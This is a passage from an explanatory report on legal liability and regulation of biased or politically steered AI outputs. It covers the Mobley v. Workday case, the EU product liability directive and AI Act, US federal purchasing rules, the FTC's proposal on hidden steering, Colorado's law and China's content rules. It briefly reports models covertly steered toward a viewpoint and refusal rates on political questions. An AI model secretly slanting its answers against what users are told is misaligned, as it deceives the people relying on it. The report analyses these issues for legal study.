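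Courts have not settled who is legally responsible for a biased or steered answer. In *Bouck*, a case about a social media platform, a court let claims proceed on the theory that the platform's generative tools could make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling does not bind other courts and that an appeals court may not uphold it. *Starbuck v. Google* has not resolved the question either, because in its motion Google did not claim immunity and assumed, for the sake of argument, that an AI output can be defamatory.

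### Discrimination by a hiring tool

Under the American discrimination-law doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody knew of or intended that effect. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 applicants under 40 but 300 of 1,000 older applicants with similar qualifications. The older group's pass rate is 60 per cent of the younger group's. The older applicants can base their initial case on that difference without explaining how the model produced it, and the employer can then try to justify the criterion.

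Derek Mobley, a black, disabled man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him. The main legal difficulty was that he had applied for jobs with those employers, not with Workday. The court ruled that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers if they had handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

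The ruling is one legal response to the problem of many hands, and it does not excuse the employers. If only employers could be liable, a vendor could sell the same biased tool to hundreds of them without being liable to any of the applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court wanted to avoid this loophole, and that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported Mobley's theory.

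In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley faced a low bar and only had to allege a common policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. The court rejected this argument, though HR Dive notes that two appeals courts had accepted it. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing says the order of 6 March changed little and let the case continue.

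The latest ruling, in June 2026, concerned California law. Workday argued that the state's law did not protect people who lived elsewhere and had applied for jobs outside California. Judge Rita Lin let the newer claims continue because the company could be liable for conduct at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates, and the applicants will need results from the product itself to prove that it does.

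### Software as a product in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own name on someone else's system or substantially modifies a system and then supplies it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them.

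The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left out products launched that day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies a chatbot can bring it under the new ones.

The EU has not postponed the directive. Member countries must put it into national law by 9 December, though some may be late. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Eight other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills.

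Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. In the directive's introductory notes, the EU rejects Matthias's conclusion almost directly by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer like the one that helped OpenAI in Georgia would be a weaker defence to an injury claim in Europe.

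Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

A claimant who still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and need not explain how the AI system works inside. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. Finland's bill leaves out that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for learned systems, although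 a developer would struggle to use it for well-known faults such as invented facts.

The directive mostly does not cover biased speech. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. Someone who loses a job because a model underrates them therefore cannot use the directive to recover their wages, nor can someone use it if a chatbot ruins their reputation, unless the harm includes something like a recognised psychological injury.

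The directive could apply if bias led to an injury, for example because a medical system gave less urgent care to patients who wrote in a dialect. But the company might argue that the answer was only information, which the directive does not count as a product. The patient would reply that the defect lay in the software that assessed the case. Courts will have to decide how far the distinction between information and software protects chatbot companies.

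### Duties on training data

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent bias before anyone is harmed. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition, applies to developers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for deciding on public benefits. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

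These duties are sensibly separate, since a rule that demanded only accurate records would not have caught the bias in Amazon's hiring tool.

The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

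The same regulation made it easier to look for bias. A company that may not process data on ethnicity cannot easily check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. Developers of high-risk systems were already allowed to use such sensitive data in limited cases. The regulation extended this permission to deployers and to developers of other models, though the permission does not require anyone to test for bias. They may use the data only when strictly necessary and when alternatives such as synthetic data would not work, and they must delete it afterwards.

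Article 10 does not require political balance. Favouring one side on taxes does not make an ordinary chatbot high-risk. The article also does not itself entitle a rejected applicant to compensation, though a company's records of its bias checks could become evidence in a discrimination case.

### Proving fault in a rule and in a model

A rejected applicant with access to the admissions program at St George's medical school could have rerun her form without the deduction for a non-European name and seen whether she would have been offered an interview. The code would have shown what the program did, though it would not have proved that the school wanted to discriminate.

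With a learned model, she would have to rely on repeated tests. Suppose the model rejects her application in 60 of 100 runs under her own name and in 45 of 100 under a typically white one. If her name never helps her, about 45 of the 60 rejections would have happened anyway:

share of rejections due to the name = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25

These tests are fairly good evidence that the model treats the names differently, and more runs would strengthen that evidence. But if she has to prove that her name probably caused her own rejection, a 25 per cent chance that it did is not enough. The chance would pass 50 per cent only if the name more than doubled the rejection rate. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed program, and a disparate-impact claim partly avoids it by starting from the results for a whole group.

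She would also need the model, prompt and settings the employer used at the time, and the developer may have replaced them since. The EU directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would help here, but they do not cover discrimination on its own. Separate EU discrimination laws can shift the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest unequal treatment.

Knowledge is hard to prove for a different reason, which is that no employee wrote the sentences about Starbuck. If a company's fixed template contained a false accusation, a claimant could ask who wrote it and what that person knew. Starbuck's best evidence against Google is therefore likely to be what its staff did after he complained. A claimant who saves a false answer, reports it and then receives it again has a stronger case than one who can show only that the model made a mistake.

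## Can a government require a neutral model?

A political slant that doesn't injure or defame anyone is usually legal, so a government that objects to one needs another way to change it. Since July 2025, the US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies, and its consumer protection regulator has proposed treating hidden steering as deceptive marketing. China has a much broader rule, which requires chatbots offered to its public to uphold the state's values.

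### The terms for federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of America's founders, as Google's Gemini did in 2024.

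Developers also may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's output, unless a user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A developer can therefore keep a slant by disclosing it, for example in a published system prompt. The word "intentionally" also excludes any unintended lean that a model picked up from its training data, which may describe much of the leftward lean that researchers have measured.

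The two principles can conflict. The order's definition of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model why black applicants get fewer interviews, a truthful answer would mention experiments with matched CVs, such as the one in Boston and Chicago. Contracting officers might disagree about whether that is evidence or dogma, and the order contains no test for deciding.

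In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. Large developers already publish most of this.

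An agency can ask for more information if its planned use requires it, as a chatbot that serves the public might. This can include system prompts, the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. It can also include changes made to comply with another government's rules, so a vendor might have to reveal that it had adapted a model to Chinese censorship or European law. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can.

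These documents would reveal a partisan instruction in a system prompt more easily than a partisan bias from tuning, because neither list includes the post-training examples. Even a published prompt may be incomplete, as Grok's may have been in July 2025.

The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. Agencies need only check models under a free open-source licence before using them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

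### What agencies have done with it

The clearest example of a neutrality clause is in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. A contractor must ensure that, unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must also run tests, including paired prompts where feasible, repeat its checks every year, and provide information about system prompts on request. If it fails to fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

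This clause is stricter than the executive order in one way, because it covers a systematic lean that nobody intended. A vendor could breach it if its model gave mostly left-leaning answers, even if the vendor did nothing to cause the lean. Read literally, the clause is also impossible to satisfy, because it requires accurate answers, and a model that correctly says vaccines do not cause autism puts the opposite viewpoint at a disadvantage. The department will presumably read "viewpoint" more narrowly, but the contract doesn't define it. The letter leaves out management and operating contracts, which cover nearly all of the department's national laboratories.

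The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, changed its position twice. The first draft of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. It banned deliberately partisan output, with no exception for judgements that users requested or could see. It also barred models from refusing government requests because of the developer's policies. This would have let an agency override many of the output policies that companies train into their models, although GSA would not have required retraining.

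The law firm Jenner & Block noted that the June draft was stricter because it required contractors to ensure neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans partisan judgements, but it requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately.

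GSA still kept considerable power over vendors. It can test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. Under the final clause, a vendor terminated for cause owes at most 25 per cent of the affected order's value for removing the model, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The executive order had set no limit.

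M-26-04 still requires neutrality terms in new contracts, so agencies that use GSA's clause may have to add their own. The Pentagon has given its buyers templates for doing so. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo under which compliance is mandatory but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had separately barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in the institute's *Tech leader* that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

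### The deceptive marketing theory

Executive Order 14319 does not cover the chatbots that companies sell to the public. The later Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how consumer law applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's truthful output. The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote.

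The proposal starts from what companies tell their customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the FTC quotes Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI calling Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes from such marketing that users expect a system to give the most accurate answer it can, unless the company tells them otherwise.

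If the company secretly trains the system to pursue some other aim, the product no longer matches what the company promised. The FTC's example is a model trained to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as this kind of mismatch because they come from technical limits, not a hidden aim.

The FTC then argues in its proposal that a company's motives for deceiving consumers are "irrelevant" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so a company that steered its model to obey a state law could still be liable. The FTC concludes from this that federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress never wrote it into the FTC Act.

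The last step in the argument weakens the one before it. A company can avoid deception by disclosing what it has done, as a passage reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains. If a company can adjust its model for a state and tell its customers about the change, it can obey both laws. They would conflict directly only if the state also banned the disclosure, and Colorado, the FTC's main example, does not appear to.

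A policy statement describes how an agency intends to enforce existing law and creates no new duties. At the end of August, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and did not link to a final version.

### Colorado's moving target

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined the case, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law while the state wrote its rules and the court considered the challenge.

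Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The new version, signed on 14 May, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) says the new law focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review. CFO Dive reports that employers must tell people when they use a covered AI tool for decisions like hiring, and must describe its role if it materially influenced a decision against someone. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

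In a footnote, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado has "materially revised" the law but maintains that it "poses many of the same concerns". It is hard to see how, since a company can describe a tool's role in a rejection without changing any of the tool's answers, and the notice gives people more information, which the FTC also wants. A company might still adjust its tool to avoid discrimination claims under other laws, but federal discrimination law creates the same pressure, and preemption displaces only state law.

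### One hiring tool, two accounts of accuracy

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for similar jobs, and a vendor has trained a hiring tool on managers' ratings of earlier candidates. The tool reproduces those ratings perfectly and accepts 400 men and 240 women. But the managers underrated women, and 120 of the women the tool rejected could do the job well. The vendor could correct for this and accept 360 women, or go further and accept 400 to make the pass rates equal.

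| Version of the tool | Women accepted | Agrees with managers (%) | Agrees with actual ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 100 | 94 |
| Corrected for unfair ratings | 360 | 94 | 100 |
| Adjusted to equal pass rates | 400 | 92 | 98 |

The original is wrong about the ability of 120 of the 2,000 people, or 6 per cent. Correcting these errors lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points when it is measured against the managers' ratings, but raises it by 6 points when it is measured against ability.

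The FTC's argument is strongest against the version with equal pass rates. If the vendor advertises a tool that finds the most capable candidates but passes 40 women who cannot do the job without disclosing this, it has misled the employer who bought it. The vendor could fix this by telling the employer that it adjusts the results to equalise pass rates. But the disclosure might reveal a different legal problem, since federal law has banned separate cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests since 1991.

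In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The corrected tool would support its case, because removing the bias makes that tool perfect. The original tool falls furthest short of a promise to find the most able people, and its vendor could be the one misleading customers if it knew about the unfair ratings and didn't disclose them.

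Real disputes are harder to settle because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, which is the information in the table's last column. Without it, the vendor and the FTC could each defend a different standard in good faith. The Department of Energy in effect favors correction, since its clause requires contractors to test for demographic bias and fix it if the government finds it. That does not contradict the FTC's position, because a buyer who asked for the correction knows about it.

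### Objections and replies

Groups that seldom agree opposed the FTC's proposal. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil and human rights organisations asked the FTC to withdraw it, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute warn in *Public Comment re* that replacing many state regulators with one federal regulator solves nothing if the rules still burden expression.

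The FTC can reply that it would judge advertising, as it always has, and would not dictate a model's answers. In its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supports the general idea, arguing that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue now that people get so much of their information from them. The FTC's reply is convincing when a company's own records show a hidden aim. If a company told staff by email to make a model favour one party while its advertisements promised objectivity, the FTC could prove deception without deciding which party was right.

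Without such a record, the FTC would have to infer the steering from the answers, which would require its own view of what the accurate answer is. That could be dangerous on subjects where the government has a stake, such as the 2020 election, where an accurate answer contradicts the president who appoints the commissioners. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC's previous AI cases concerned deceptive claims about AI products. One was against DoNotPay, which had claimed that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. The FTC could test that claim without taking a political position.

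The law firm ZwillGen objects to the word "accurate". Its *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) accepts that the FTC's theory has intuitive appeal but argues that it misunderstands how companies build AI systems. A summary, a love poem or advice about a divorce can be good or bad, but there may be no correct version to measure it against. The FTC partly answers this objection in a passage quoted by Arnold & Porter (2026), which says users expect output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives". By that standard, a good poem is one that does what the user asked. The standard does not help with a request such as "summarise the abortion debate", which leaves the hard choices to the model.

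Supporters can also call disclosure a modest demand. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that the proposal emphasises disclosure and does not ban steering outright, so a company could keep any policy it disclosed.

The FTC would not accept a disclaimer buried in the terms of service, and it wants disclosures to become more prominent the further a model departs from what users expect. Hardly anyone reads OpenAI's or Anthropic's published policies before using a chatbot, so either company could be fully open about a policy and still fail this test. The FTC also does not define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins, so cautious companies might attach warnings to everything or drop policies they could lawfully keep.

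### Is a model's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control what people say, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether this protection covers a chatbot's answers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) bases its objection to the FTC's proposal on two decisions about other technology. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court held that video games are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just to achieve a better balance of views.

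If *Moody* extends to language models, a law requiring political balance in all chatbots would probably fail. A developer that writes a policy and trains a model to follow it resembles an editor. The comparison is weaker for a slant that came from the training data, because nobody at the company chose to express it. The court in *Moody* left open how it would treat algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same protection would apply if a company left decisions about content to an AI.

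In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. A trial judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, and let most of the case continue. The ruling does not bind other courts.

The FTC may not need to answer this question, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A case about the claim that Claude is "accurate" would concern an advertisement, even if some of Claude's answers were evidence. The government can also require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising to prevent deception. But a company would consider it controversial to announce that its model puts ideology before accuracy. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a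 California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have forced them to express opinions on contested subjects.

Purchasing rules are easier to defend because the government may choose what it buys, but they too have limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups that accepted money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme the government was funding. By analogy, an agency could require a neutral model for its own staff but would have a weaker case for requiring the company's public chatbot to be neutral as well.

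### China's rules for generated content

China regulates models' answers directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that serve the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Models may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The measures also call for accurate output and steps against discrimination by ethnicity, sex or age. A law can therefore call for accuracy and fairness while also imposing censorship, so those provisions are weak evidence of how freely a model can answer.

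A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Its 2024 version, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, requires providers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Providers must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. To pass, the model must therefore give acceptable answers about China, not just refuse to discuss it. Providers also may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it contains illegal or harmful content.

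Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behave roughly as one would expect under such rules. In the 2026 tests described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused far more political questions than GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek-V3 gave the Oversight Board only favourable opinions of China's leaders and institutions. These opinions probably came from the model's weights, so people who use it outside China can encounter them too.

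Refusals alone are poor evidence of a government mandate, since the American model Claude Sonnet 4 refused more of the board's requests about restrictive places than DeepSeek-V3 did. The uniform praise is better evidence, although Chinese state media in the training data could produce some of it without a mandate. A deployer can also undo part of the effect, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had tuned to answer questions the original avoided.

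### Buying, disclosing and mandating

The American and Chinese measures differ most in what a company can do if it disagrees.

| Type of rule | Example | Who must follow it | What a company that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | Executive Order 14319 | Companies that sell models to US agencies | Give up those sales |
| Disclosure duty | The FTC's proposal | Companies that market AI to Americans | Keep the policy and tell users |
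| Content mandate | China's 2023 measures | Providers that serve the public in China | Leave the market |

A purchasing condition can come close to a mandate if the government is a large enough customer, because a developer may not want to train one model for agencies and another for everyone else. Executive Order 14319 makes this more likely because it covers how a company develops a model as well as how the model behaves in government use. A developer could easily limit the effect by using a separate system prompt for agencies, though a prompt does not always override what a model learned in training.

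A disclosure duty can also put pressure on content if investigators pursue only some policies. If the FTC pursued undisclosed steering to the left but ignored undisclosed steering to the right, it would push companies to the right without banning any answer. Companies would have more reason to trust the rule if the FTC applied it to both. Grok is a possible test of whether it would, because xAI markets the model as truth-seeking and The Decoder saw signs that someone had steered its answers on transgender rights to the right.

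None of the American measures does much to restrain the government when it runs a chatbot itself. The purchasing rules require vendors to make promises to agencies, and Executive Order 14319 expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. If an official told the America.gov chatbot to stop answering questions about past elections, the company that supplied the model would not have broken its contract, and a citizen could not use the order to demand an answer.
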